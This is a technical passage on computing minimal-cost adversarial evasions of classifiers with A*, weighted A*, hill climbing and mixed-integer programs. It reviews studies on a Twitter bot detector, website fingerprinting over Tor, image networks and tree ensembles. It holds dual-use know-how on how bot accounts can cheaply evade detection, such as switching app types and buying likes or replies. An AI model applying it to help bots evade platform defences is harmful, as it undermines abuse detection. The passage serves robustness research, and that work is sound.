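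For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and a threshold of 0, r(x) has a simple formula that uses D, the dual norm of w. D is the largest change in the score per unit of cost. For the L1 norm, D is the largest absolute weight. For a weighted L1 norm, where cᵢ is the cost per unit change in feature i, D is the largest value of |wᵢ|/cᵢ. For the L2 norm, D is the Euclidean length of w, and for L∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights.

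A change Δ alters the score by w·Δ, which is at most D‖Δ‖ in absolute value. To reach the boundary, the score must change by |f(x)|, so the change costs at least |f(x)|/D. An attacker in the relaxed space can achieve exactly this cost by putting all his effort into the direction that gives the most change per unit. Therefore

r(x) = |f(x)|/D.

In the toy detector that uses only age and replies, the account with a score of 1.0 has r(x) = 1.0/0.4 = 2.5. A* adds replies one at a time. Each reply raises g by 1 and lowers h by 1, so p stays at 2.5 until the third reply flips the label at a cost of 3. Every path that starts by changing the age has a p of at least 3.4. A* therefore expands three accounts. Uniform-cost search expands about four times as many because it explores every account within two changes of the start.

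The proof that h is admissible compares three quantities for any input x that has not met the goal and any adversarial example x′ that the attacker can reach from it:

r(x) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ cost of any path from x to x′.

The first inequality holds because x′ is a point in the relaxed space that meets the goal, and r(x) is the distance to the nearest such point. The second is the triangle inequality, since a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the straight line. The second gap can be large. In the bucket example, a path of cost 6 can connect two vectors that are only 2 apart.

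This proof only requires that no edge cost less than the distance between its ends. If raising a feature costs 2 and lowering it costs 5, for example, a norm with a weight of 2 still gives an admissible heuristic, although a weaker one. An analyst can also build admissible heuristics without real-valued features. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) describes pattern databases, which merge many states of a problem into fewer abstract ones, solve that smaller problem exactly and store the distances. Both the norm and the stored distances are admissible because every solution of the original problem remains available in the easier one at no higher cost.

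The choice of relaxed space also affects the heuristic. In the three-flag example, the weighted L1 norm gives D = max(4/3, 3/2, 2/2) = 1.5, so h at the start is 5/1.5, or about 3.33. This relaxation allows the attacker to remove more than one whole unit of B. If each flag must stay between 0 and 1, the cheapest relaxed attack removes all of B and half of A, at a cost of 3.5. The smaller space gives a higher estimate that is still below the true minimum of 4.

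### Exact distances and consistency

An exact distance also has a useful property called consistency. A heuristic h is consistent if h(v) ≤ cost(v, v′) + h(v′) for every edge from v to v′, so the estimate never falls by more than the cost of the edge. The distance r satisfies this because an attacker in the relaxed space could go from v to v′ and then to the adversarial point nearest v′, and that route is at least as long as r(v), the distance from v to its own nearest adversarial point.

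With a consistent heuristic, A* has found the cheapest path to a node by the time it expands that node, so it never reopens a closed node. If the heuristic is only admissible, A* still finds the minimum cost but may expand the same nodes repeatedly. Dechter and Pearl analysed when A* expands no node that another algorithm could safely skip. A* has this property if the heuristic is consistent, apart from the choice between equally ranked nodes.

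The heuristic must measure the distance to the score the attacker wants to reach. To be labelled "human" with at least 75% confidence, the toy account must reach a score of about −1.10, so the right heuristic is (f(x) + 1.10)/D. At the start it equals 2.10/0.4 = 5.25, and the true minimum is six replies. Kulynych and colleagues give the formula |f(x)|/D, which measures the distance to the ordinary boundary at 0. Beyond that boundary, its value increases as the account gets closer to its goal. At a score of −1.0 it gives 2.5, although one more reply is enough. This overestimate makes the heuristic inadmissible, so the guarantee no longer holds.

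### A* on the three-flag detector

The next table shows the cost so far and the heuristic for each node in the three-flag example, except the one with all flags removed, which the search never needs. The last three columns show each node's priority in ordinary A* and in weighted A* with k = 2 and k = 3.

| Flags removed | g | h | g + h | g + 2h | g + 3h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |
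| A | 3 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| A and B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary A* expands the start and then the node without B, which has the lowest value at 3.33. This generates two adversarial examples, with costs of 5 and 4. The search then expands the node without A, because its value of 3.67 means it could still lead to an attack that costs less than 4, but both of its neighbours cost 5. The node without B and C and the node without C are now tied for the lowest value on the open list, at 4. Whichever the search takes first, it returns the attack that removes B and C, at a cost of 4.

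This run shows why the search applies the goal test when it removes a node from the open list, not when it generates the node. A search that stopped at the first adversarial example it generated might have returned the one with cost 5.

The general proof works the same way. Let m be the minimal adversarial cost. Until the search ends, the open list always contains a node that lies on a cheapest path and has the correct cost so far. At first this is the start, and when the search expands such a node, the next one on the path replaces it. Its g plus the true remaining cost equals m. An admissible h never exceeds the true remaining cost, so the node's g + h is at most m. An attack that costs more than m has a higher g + h, so the search does not remove it while such a node is on the list. The first adversarial example the search removes therefore costs exactly m.

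By the same argument, the lowest g + h on the open list is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost at any point in the search. An analyst who runs out of time before A* returns an attack still has a proof that no attack has a cost below this value.

### Paying for speed with a weaker guarantee

Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic h by a number k greater than 1. This favours nodes that seem close to the goal over nodes with a low cost so far, so the search usually finds an attack sooner. The scaled heuristic may overestimate the remaining cost, but by at most a factor of k. The node on the lowest-cost path therefore has a value, g + k × h, of at most k × m, where m is the minimum cost. The search returns an attack only if its value, which equals its cost, is no higher than that node's value, so the attack costs at most k × m.

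With k = 2, the search expands the start, then the node without A, which has a value of 4.33, and the node without B, which has a value of 4.67. It then returns the attack that removes B and C, at a cost of 4. With k = 3, the node without A has the lowest value, 5, and both attacks that follow from it also have a value of 5. The node without B has a value of 6, so the search returns an attack with a cost of 5 without generating the cheapest one.

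The theorem guarantees only that the attack found with k = 3 costs at most 12. Conversely, an attack of cost 5 proves that the minimum is at least 5/3, or about 1.67. The analyst can get a tighter bound from the open list by using the unweighted heuristic. The list still contains the node without B, with g + h = 3.33, and every cost is a whole number, so the minimum must be 4 or 5. Using both bounds takes almost no extra work, since the search has already computed g and h.

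In Kulynych and colleagues' bot experiments, weighted searches came much closer to the minimum than the factor k guarantees. This is common when the heuristic is good, but only the factor k and the lower bound are proven.

### Classifiers with curved boundaries

Computing r(x) exactly for a neural network can be hard, as the theorem of Katz and colleagues suggests, but A* doesn't need the exact distance. Any proven lower bound on r(x) is admissible, because r(x) never exceeds the cost of any path.

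Formal verifiers can compute such bounds, and so can faster methods that bound a network's output analytically. According to Kulynych and colleagues, most of these methods only handle Lp costs, work within a box of allowed feature values and take far longer than the formula for a linear model. The search needs a new bound for each input it reaches, so a very precise method can take more time than it saves. If a certified bound is tight at one input and loose at its neighbour, the heuristic can be inconsistent, and the search must then be able to reopen closed nodes.

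One simple bound uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance. An input with a positive score f(x) is at least f(x)/L from the boundary. For a linear model, the smallest such L is the dual norm D, and the bound is exact. For a curved score, L must be at least the steepest slope of the function, so the bound is loose wherever the function is flatter.

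Kulynych and colleagues also try an estimate based on a first-order Taylor expansion. It replaces the score function f with its tangent at x and gives f(x) divided by the dual norm of the gradient at x. This is quick to compute, but the proof of optimality no longer holds, because the score may fall faster away from x than at x.

Suppose a classifier has one feature x between 0 and 3 and labels an input "bot" when the score f(x) = 4 − x² is above 0. At x = 1 the score is 3, and the boundary at x = 2 is a distance of 1 away. The slope has magnitude 2 at x = 1 and at most 6 over the whole range. The Lipschitz bound is 3/6 = 0.5, which is low but admissible. The Taylor estimate is 3/2 = 1.5, which is too high. At x = 0 the slope is 0, so the Taylor estimate is infinite, although the boundary is only 2 away.

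The Taylor estimate is safe if the score is convex. A convex score never falls below its tangents, so an attacker who needs to lower it must move at least the estimated distance. For other functions, an analyst can check the result by also running uniform-cost search, as Kulynych and colleagues did for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Every attack found with the estimate in that test was minimal, which is encouraging for that model but does not prove anything about others.

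### How large the search can get

Kulynych and colleagues motivate the heuristic with a calculation for the toy bot detector. Every account has four possible changes, and each feature can move at most 30 steps up or down. They conclude that the graph has at most 4^30 nodes, about 10^18, and that a search expanding one node per nanosecond could take 36 years.

The bound is true but far too high, because 4^30 is the number of sequences of 30 changes, and many different sequences lead to the same account. Each feature can end up at one of 61 values, from 30 steps down to 30 steps up, so there are at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 accounts. A search with a closed list expands each account once, which would take less than four microseconds at the same speed.

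The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with 61 values each give about 7 × 10^17 inputs, which would take about 23 years to expand at one per nanosecond. The bot detector of Kulynych and colleagues has 11 counts in up to 20 buckets each and six yes/no flags for the apps an account uses. That makes up to 1.3 × 10^16 possible accounts, which would take about five months to expand at the same rate.

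Uniform-cost search stops once it reaches the minimum, so it explores only inputs that cost no more to reach than the cheapest attack. A* can also skip an input if its g + h is above the minimum, but it must expand every input that it can reach through nodes whose g + h is below the minimum. How much this saves depends on the size of h compared with the edge costs. If every change costs 1, h is always below 1, and the minimum is 5, then every input within four changes has g + h below 5, and A* has to expand all of them, just as uniform-cost search does. Kulynych and colleagues saw this happen with two of the three norms they tried.

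Kulynych and colleagues also claim that their method can compute a classifier's robustness for discrete inputs whenever it can be computed for continuous ones. This is true if it means only that A* will finish on a finite graph. But uniform-cost search will also finish, without a heuristic, so the claim is useful only if it means that A* is fast, and then it is false. For a linear score, computing the continuous distance takes one division, while finding the cheapest attack on yes/no features with different costs is the minimum-knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, A* with this heuristic must be slow on some linear detectors.

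A* can be slow even when the problem is easy. Suppose a detector has 40 flags, all on, each with weight 2 and a removal cost of 1, and the account's score is 39. Removing 19 flags leaves a score of 1, so the attacker needs to remove 20, and any 20 will do. The heuristic after k removals is (39 − 2k)/2 = 19.5 − k. Adding the cost so far, k, gives 19.5 for every combination of up to 19 flags. This is below the minimum cost of 20, so A* expands every one of these combinations, about 480 billion. The sorting method for equal costs solves this problem immediately.

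Every cost here is a whole number, so the analyst can round the heuristic up from 19.5 − k to 20 − k without overestimating the true cost. Every node then has a value of 20, and if the search breaks ties in favour of the nodes furthest from the start, it reaches an adversarial example after 20 expansions. With unequal costs and weights, rounding closes only part of the gap between the relaxed distance and the true cost, and the worst case remains hard.

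### A* on image networks

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) applied A* to image classifiers at about the same time as Kulynych and colleagues. It searches for the maximum safe radius of an image, which is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. This radius is the minimal adversarial cost when cost is measured as distance.

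Their method turns the continuous space of images into a graph in which each edge changes one input value by a fixed step τ. The nearest adversarial example may lie between grid points, but they prove that if τ is small enough for the network's Lipschitz constants, the nearest one on the grid is at most half a grid cell's diagonal further away. This error can still be large, up to 1.4 in L2 distance for an image of 784 pixels and a step of 0.1.

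The heuristic is a certified Lipschitz bound. It divides the gap in confidence between the image's current class and the runner-up by the sum of the current class's Lipschitz constant and the largest Lipschitz constant among the other classes. The sum is necessary because the current class's confidence may fall while another's rises.

Wu and colleagues measure the distance so far as the straight-line distance from the original image, whereas Kulynych and colleagues add up the steps. The two agree in the L1 norm as long as no step undoes an earlier one, but they can differ in the L2 norm. For example, two steps of length τ on different pixels leave the image only about 1.41τ from the original, but after the first step, the distance so far plus the remaining distance is 2τ. The priority of an intermediate image can therefore exceed the final distance even if the heuristic is admissible, so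 the standard optimality proof for A* doesn't cover the L2 case.

In Wu and colleagues' tool, A* computes a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Monte Carlo tree search computes the upper bound by trying random sequences of changes and gradually concentrating on the ones that work best. For one image of a handwritten 4, the bounds after a few iterations were 0.012 and 2.84 in L2 distance, a ratio of more than 200. Each A* iteration took minutes at first and up to hours as the tree grew. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes to more of the image but kept the number of iterations fixed, the bounds moved further apart. This agrees with their theorem that the running time grows exponentially with the number of input values.

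The same search is more practical as an attack. Wu and colleagues multiplied the heuristic by a constant to find adversarial examples faster, but the search then no longer gave a lower bound. On handwritten digits, their tool changed 6.1 pixels on average, compared with 7.1 for the best of five other attack tools. On small colour photographs, one of those tools changed 2.6 pixels on average, compared with 2.9 for theirs. These averages are only upper bounds on the average minimum number of pixels an attack must change.

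## Experiments on bot detection and website fingerprinting

Kulynych and colleagues tried graph search on two classifiers. One is a Twitter bot detector with a linear score, for which A* can find provably minimal attacks. The other recognises websites from encrypted traffic, for which they had to use an approximate method.

The bibliography dblp lists the paper by Kulynych and colleagues only as a preprint. They released their code as a library called trickster. The software index ecosyste.ms shows that the library has an open-source licence and instructions for downloading the data, and that it was last changed in December 2022. The library's owners have since archived it. Kireev and colleagues later reused the graph method and the bot data in a peer-reviewed paper, but two of them had worked on the first study, so their results are not an independent replication.

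### The accounts and the detector

The accounts come from Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), who recorded about 65 million tweets over 30 days in April 2016 for *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*. They grouped accounts by number of followers, and four undergraduates labelled a sample of each group as bots or humans. Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 accounts from the least popular group, which they describe as having fewer than 1,000 followers, although the group's range is 900 to 1,100.

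The labels are fairly reliable. All four students agreed on 93% of the accounts in this group and settled the rest by discussion. *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter* (2021), which uses the same labels, reports 89% agreement across all groups and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. But Gilani and colleagues define "bot" broadly, as any account that consistently uses automation, including those of news organisations that post automatically. The detector therefore learns to recognise automated accounts, whether or not they are harmful.

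The detector is a logistic regression on 11 counts, each sorted into up to 20 buckets, and six yes/no flags for the types of app used to post. It labelled 88% of the test accounts correctly, against a baseline of 65%. Kulynych and colleagues left out three ratios, such as followers to friends, because they did not have the original tweets and could not work out how changing an account would affect the ratios. They then attacked 41 bot accounts.

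### How many changes an evasion takes

Changing the label from "bot" to "human" took an average of 2.2 changes (standard deviation 1.6), and getting a "human" label with at least 75% confidence took an average of 3.9 (standard deviation 2.7). With only 41 accounts, chance alone could move the first average by about 0.5 in either direction and the second by about 0.8.

One change means moving a count up or down by one bucket, or adding or dropping one type of app, and the effort this takes varies widely. In one of the ten attacks that Kulynych and colleagues print, the account's owner stops using apps of the type "other" and moves from the bucket of 19 to 32 retweets to the one of 12 to 19. These two changes raise the classifier's confidence that the account is human from 12% to 58%. In another attack, the owner moves from the bucket of 56 to 766 tweets to the one of 27 to 56, which counts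 as one change but could mean hundreds fewer tweets. Some attacks require waiting for the account to age into the next bucket, which can take three months.

All ten attacks alter the list of apps. In eight of them, the owner stops using his only type of app, such as "automation" or "marketing", and posts from a mobile app instead, sometimes along with one other type. This may work so well because the detector learned from labels that rest partly on the list of apps. The students saw each account's list, and Gilani and colleagues had them consider it because it can reveal automation.

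Some of the altered accounts may be impossible. Five of the ten attacks raise the number of app types from one to two, but none changes the total number of apps, which the detector also uses. An account that used a single app cannot post from two types of app unless that total also rises. If raising the total counted as another change, the true minimum for those accounts would be higher.

### What the ratios of 26 and 486 mean

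Kulynych and colleagues compare each minimum with the account's distance to the decision boundary in the relaxed space, measuring both in the L1 norm, where one change counts as 2. The discrete minimum was up to 26 times the relaxed distance for the ordinary goal and up to 486 times for 75% confidence. They conclude that the relaxed measure makes the detector look much easier to evade than it is.

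The discrete minimum is larger than the relaxed distance, but the maximum ratio between them exaggerates the difference. One change counts as 2 in these units, so the discrete minimum can never be below 2, while the relaxed distance shrinks towards zero as an account approaches the boundary. An account that needs one change and lies 0.077 from the boundary therefore has a ratio of 26. The averages are much closer. The relaxed distance averaged 2.18, and the discrete minimum averaged 2.2 changes, or 4.4 in the same units. If both averages cover the same accounts, the typical gap is a factor of about two.

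The figure of 486 seems to compare two different goals. The minimum is for a "human" label with 75% confidence, but Kulynych and colleagues probably measured the relaxed distance to the ordinary boundary at 0, as in their formula. An account labeled "bot" scores above 0 and must fall to about −1.10 to meet the stricter goal, so its relaxed distance to that goal is at least 1.10/D, where D is the detector's largest weight. The ten printed accounts start with scores between 2.0 and 5.6. If they are typical, an average distance of 2.18 puts D between about 0.9 and 2.6, and the relaxed distance to the stricter goal is then at least 0.4. A minimum 486 times as high would mean more than 100 changes, but the average was 3.9.

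The same formula would make the heuristic inadmissible in general, but not in this experiment. For scores between 0 and the goal of −1.10, it gives at most 1.10/D. In the printed attack that drops "other" and some retweets, two changes with a combined L1 distance of at most 4 lower the score by 2.32, so D is at least 0.58 and the formula gives at most 1.9. Every account that has not reached the goal is at least one change away from it, which is an L1 distance of 2. The heuristic therefore never overestimates the remaining distance, and the high-confidence attacks are minimal too.

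### Search time and the price of a guarantee

A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search for the ordinary goal, and 2 to 31 times fewer for 75% confidence. Uniform-cost search still finished first in some cases, because A* has to compute a heuristic for every account it generates. Kulynych and colleagues attribute these cases to their Python code. Reaching 75% confidence took up to 100 times as long as reaching the ordinary goal.

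Weighted A* with a weight of 5 cut the search time by three orders of magnitude. At that weight, the theorem allows attacks with up to five times the minimum cost, but with weights of 2, 3, 5 and 10, every attack for the ordinary goal had the minimum cost. For 75% confidence, a few attacks exceeded the minimum by at most 20%, for example by making six changes when five were enough.

Hill climbing, which keeps only the best account at each step, did just as well, though it doesn't guarantee a minimal-cost attack. All its attacks for the ordinary goal were minimal, and those for 75% confidence cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. These comparisons were possible only because the exact search found the true minimum.

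Greedy methods did worse in a larger test. Kireev and colleagues compared a greedy attack with the minimum-cost attacks found by uniform-cost search on financial transactions, using three types of classifier. The median greedy attack was minimal, but the average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost more than 100 times as much. Hill climbing's good results on 41 Twitter accounts with a linear score may therefore not hold for other data or classifiers.

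The choice of norm made a large difference to the speed of A*. Every change costs the same, so all three norms describe the same problem and differ only in their units:

| Norm | Cost of one change | Average heuristic | Heuristic in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

A heuristic value of less than one change only affects the order in which A* expands accounts that are equally far from the start, so A* still searches layer by layer, like uniform-cost search. The L2 and L∞ searches expanded slightly fewer accounts than uniform-cost search but took as long. The L1 heuristic averages more than one change, so A* can expand promising accounts in the next layer before unpromising ones in the current layer.

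The L∞ estimate is so low because the L∞ norm counts only the largest change to any position, so an attacker can change all of the roughly 200 positions in the vector by up to that amount at once. D is the sum of the absolute weights under L∞ and the largest of them under L1. The two averages imply that the sum is about 37 times the largest weight.

The graph allows a better heuristic than any of the three. Let G be the largest drop in score that a single change can cause. An account with score f then needs at least f/G changes, rounded up, to reach a score of 0. One change moves the vector by a distance of 2 in the L1 norm, so G is at most 2D and this estimate is never lower than the L1 heuristic.

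Kulynych and colleagues also report a random baseline, which they describe as A* with a random number between 0 and 2 in place of the heuristic. Its attacks cost up to 11 times the minimum. The description must be incomplete, because A* with those random numbers would return an attack at most one change above the minimum. Each change costs 2, so a random number up to 2 never overestimates the remaining cost for an account that still needs changes. The baseline probably ignored the cost of the changes already made. Their ordinary A* evidently included that cost, because otherwise a higher weight on the heuristic would not have changed the order of the search.

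### Other models

Kulynych and colleagues also ran A* on a detector with a curved boundary, a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel. Its accuracy was 88%, the same as the logistic regression's. This is the test in which every attack found with the Taylor estimate was minimal. A* expanded far fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, but it saved time only with a weight above 2 because this model's gradient is slow to compute.

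They then asked whether an attacker who does not know the detector's weights could reuse attacks on another model. They took the minimal attacks on the logistic regression and ran them through four other models trained on the same accounts:

| Model | Accuracy | Fooled by ordinary attacks | Fooled by 75%-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, layers of 2,000 and 500 units | 80% | 49% | 84% |
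| Neural network, layers of 20 and 10 units | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 88% | 73% | 100% |

The ordinary attacks transfer badly to the neural networks because a minimal attack stops as soon as it crosses one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further on. The final confidence in "human" is between 50% and 58% in the printed attacks that show it. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that minimal attacks often exploit a quirk of a single model, while high-confidence attacks make the account resemble the real human accounts in the training data.

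An attacker who cannot see the detector would therefore do better to aim for 75% confidence, which takes 3.9 changes instead of 2.2. A copied attack that fools the second model is not proven minimal for that model, and a much smaller one may exist. The transfer rates may also include some accounts that the second model already mistook for humans before any change. This could explain part of the larger neural network's rate, since it misclassifies one account in five.

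### Evasion priced in dollars

If every change counts equally, one extra reply counts as much as three months of waiting. Kulynych and colleagues therefore ran a second version with the prices they had found online, from $0.025 for a like to $2 for a reply. In this version, the owner can only increase four features, which are the numbers of tweets and replies and the average numbers of likes and retweets per tweet, and cannot change any others.

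The price of a change is the gap between the current value and the bottom of the next bucket, times the unit price. An account with 20 replies that moves into the bucket starting at 26 needs at least six more, at a cost of $12. The results for the two goals were:

| Goal | Accounts that can evade | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" label | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
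| "Human" with 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

These costs are exact for the graph. Kulynych and colleagues found them with uniform-cost search instead of A* for simplicity, and left the design of a heuristic for dollar costs to later work. They hardly needed a heuristic, because four features with at most 20 buckets each allow no more than 160,000 possible accounts. A search of that size can also prove that no attack exists. For 30% of the accounts, no combination of changes on the price list flips the label. Accounts that the detector classified as bots with more than about 80% confidence were the least likely to have a successful attack.

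The averages cover only the accounts that can evade, about 29 accounts for the ordinary goal and 8 for the stricter one. The maximum cost is lower for the stricter goal because the accounts with the highest costs can't reach it and are left out of the second row. No account can reach 75% confidence at a lower cost than 50%.

The $35.70 figure is not a reliable minimum for what an account owner would pay. The calculation leaves out changes to the types of app he posts from, though all ten of the printed minimal attacks made such a change. A real owner with this option might pay far less. Another simplification lowers the figure. Likes per tweet is an average, so an account with 50 tweets needs 50 more likes to raise it by one, but the calculation, as Kulynych and colleagues describe it, charges for a single like. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

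The later study, by Kireev and colleagues, suggests that a defender could remove the purchasable features with almost no loss of accuracy. It used all of the roughly 3,400 labelled accounts and assumed that an attacker can buy older accounts, likes and retweets. Blanking out every feature the attacker could buy lowered the detectors' average accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3%, and no attack in the study's model could then work. Without this defence, a greedy attack succeeded on 87% of the accounts when cost did not matter, but on only 22% when it had to cost no more than the account would earn.

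### Hiding web traffic from a classifier

In website fingerprinting, someone who watches a user's encrypted connection guesses which site the user is visiting. The watcher cannot read the pages but can see how many packets travel in each direction and in what order. The main targets are users of Tor, a network that conceals who is visiting which site. The user wants to evade the watcher's classifier while adding as little traffic as possible.

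Kulynych and colleagues simulated a censor trying to detect visits to sites on a list. They used 18,004 recorded visits over Tor, half to 90 sites censored in China, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia and half to 5,000 other popular sites. The censor's classifier was an SVM with an RBF kernel. Its inputs were the total number of packets in each direction and 100 points along the running count of packets. It correctly classified 97.8% of the test visits, against a baseline of 50%. The reported training and test sets add up to only 17,108 visits, which leaves about 900 unexplained.

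The user can add dummy packets, which both ends of the connection discard, but can't remove packets without damaging the page. Each edge in the transformation graph adds one dummy packet, in either direction, between any two existing packets, and has a weight of 1. The classifier interpolates the packet counts to get its 100 points, so the number of added packets no longer corresponds to a simple distance between vectors, which rules out the admissible heuristic from the relaxed problem. Kulynych and colleagues instead used hill climbing, guided by the classifier's score and limited to 5,000 steps. This method only requires querying the classifier, not knowing its parameters.

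The website fingerprinting experiment used 577 visits that the classifier had identified as going to sites on the censor's list. Each had fewer than 2,000 packets, and the average was 1,750. Hill climbing fooled the classifier every time, adding 12 dummy packets on average (less than 1% extra traffic) and at most 52. The search took 0.8 seconds per visit. Adding packets at random succeeded almost as often and took only 0.3 seconds, but it required many more packets.

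Four existing defences did much worse on the same visits, adding as many as 3,000 dummy packets. Decoy pages, CS-BuFLO and WTF-PAD succeeded in only 70% to 80% of cases, and the last two often failed on visits of fewer than 1,000 packets. BuFLO succeeded more often than the other three but added the most dummy packets.

Kulynych and colleagues call the hill-climbing result a "tight upper bound" on the cost of any successful defence. The padded visits did fool the classifier, so the result is an upper bound, but the researchers computed no exact minimum that could show it is tight. An exhaustive search for that minimum would soon become impractical. There are about 3,500 ways to add one packet to a visit of 1,750 packets, and about six million ways to add two. Trying them all could prove that a visit needs at least three added packets, but not that it needs 12. Hill climbing's near-perfect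 score on the bot detector is weak evidence that the bound is tight, because that detector was linear and the website-fingerprinting classifier is not.

Not knowing the true minimum does not affect the comparison with the existing defences, because 3,000 packets are wasteful whether the minimum is 12 or 5. It matters more that hill climbing sees the whole visit before deciding where to add packets and can query the censor's own classifier thousands of times, while a browser has to add its dummy packets as the page loads and its user doesn't know which classifier the censor runs. The censor can also retrain the classifier on padded traffic.

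Kulynych and colleagues did not test whether the padded visits would fool a different classifier. The best fingerprinting classifiers at the time were deep neural networks, which need more data than the researchers had. They expected results similar to those of the bot study, where the minimal attacks fooled a different model between 38% and 74% of the time. If so, a user who added only 12 packets might still be recognised on many visits.

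## Exact attacks on tree ensembles

Many detectors for tabular data are tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. An ensemble's score jumps only when a feature crosses a threshold, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The distance formula that guided A* in the attack on the linear bot detector doesn't apply either.

Exact attacks on tree ensembles use the trees' thresholds. If an ensemble compares a feature with K thresholds, they divide its values into K + 1 intervals, and the score depends only on which interval the value is in. An exact attack therefore only has to choose one interval per feature, even if the features are continuous. Searching these intervals cannot miss a cheaper attack, whereas searching the grids that graph search needs for other classifiers can. However, 50 features with ten intervals each still give 10^50 combinations.

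The proof from 3-SAT showed that no method is likely to be fast on every ensemble, but two exact methods work on many trained ones. One solves the whole problem with a MILP solver, and the other runs a best-first search over the leaves of the trees.

### One tree as a mixed-integer linear program

Kantchelian and colleagues explain their MILP with a single tree that reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It first tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₀ < 1 and outputs −2 for yes and 1 for no. If x₀ is 2 or more, it tests whether x₁ < 1 and outputs −1 for yes and 2 for no. The attacker starts at x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 3, which scores −2, and wants a positive score. (The caption of their figure gives the −1 leaf the value 1, but their constraint uses −1. The cheapest attack is the same either way.)

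The program has two kinds of variables. Each test gets a yes/no variable, so p₀ = 1 means x₀ < 2, p₁ = 1 means x₀ < 1 and p₂ = 1 means x₁ < 1. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, from l₁ for the −2 leaf to l₄ for the 2 leaf, which equals 1 if the input ends up there. The full program for the L0 cost is:

minimise 1 − p₁ + p₂ subject to

1. p₁ ≤ p₀
2. l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
3. l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)
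4. l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
5. l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄
6. −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

Line 1 keeps the tests consistent, because a number below 1 is also below 2. If a feature has more thresholds, its variables form a chain p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K, sorted by threshold. Line 2 makes one leaf active. Lines 3 to 5 tie the leaves to the tests. At the root, exactly one side of the tree contains the active leaf, so line 3 is an equation. Lower down, lines 4 and 5 are inequalities because the input may never reach a test, in which case neither of its leaves is active. Line 6 is the mislabel constraint, which adds up the values of the active leaves. An ensemble needs lines 2 to 5 for every tree, but only one mislabel constraint over the leaves of all the trees.

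At the starting point, p₀ = p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. Line 4 then forces l₂ to be 0, so l₁ is 1 and the score is −2, which violates line 6. Raising x₀ to 1 sets p₁ to 0. Now l₁ must be 0, so l₂ is 1, the score is 1 and the cost is 1. Only six combinations of intervals exist, so the result is easy to check:

| x₀ | x₁ | Score | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 or more | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
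| below 1 | below 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | below 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 or more | 1 or more | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 or more | below 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The costs are calculated as if the attacker moves each feature to the nearest edge of its new interval. A test such as x₁ < 1 excludes the edge, so Kantchelian and colleagues move the feature 0.0001 past it.

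The objective turns these costs into weights on the test variables. For the squared L2 cost, x₀ contributes 0 if it stays below 1, 1 if it moves to between 1 and 2, and 4 if it moves to 2 or more. The expression 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ takes these values, and adding 4p₂ for the other feature gives the full objective, 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. The L∞ cost is the largest change rather than a sum, so the program instead minimises an extra variable b and requires the change in each feature to be at most b, here 2 − p₀ − p₁ ≤ b and 2p₂ ≤ b.

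The construction works for any attack cost that is a sum of per-feature costs, because the weights come from a list of costs, one per interval. For example, raising a value can cost more than lowering it. Dependencies between features become further constraints. In a one-hot encoded category with K positions, each position has one test that equals 1 if the position is 0, and these tests must sum to K − 1.

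An attacker who wants a safety margin replaces the 0 in the mislabel constraint with a higher number. Researchers use the same technique for counterfactual explanations, which tell someone the smallest change that would have reversed a decision about them. Vidal and Ferry report that optimal explanations often lie so close to the decision boundary that they fail once the model is retrained. For random forests, one group they cite calculated how far to raise the threshold so that an explanation remains valid with a chosen probability.

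### How a solver proves the minimum

A MILP solver starts by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. For the L0 version of the example, the relaxed program has an optimum of 2/7, reached by an impossible input that is 3/7 in the first leaf and 2/7 each in the second and fourth, with a score of exactly 0. Every real attack also satisfies the relaxed program's constraints, so the number of features it changes is at least 2/7. That number is whole, so it is at least 1, and the attack that raises x₀ to 1 is optimal.

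On larger problems the two bounds rarely meet at first, so the solver uses branch and bound. It picks a test variable with a fractional value and solves one case with the variable set to 0 and another with it set to 1. It drops a case if the lower bound there is at least the cost of the cheapest attack found so far, and splits it again otherwise. An analyst who stops the solver early still has an attack and a lower bound. Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous because the constraints already force them to 0 or 1, so the solver has fewer variables to split on.

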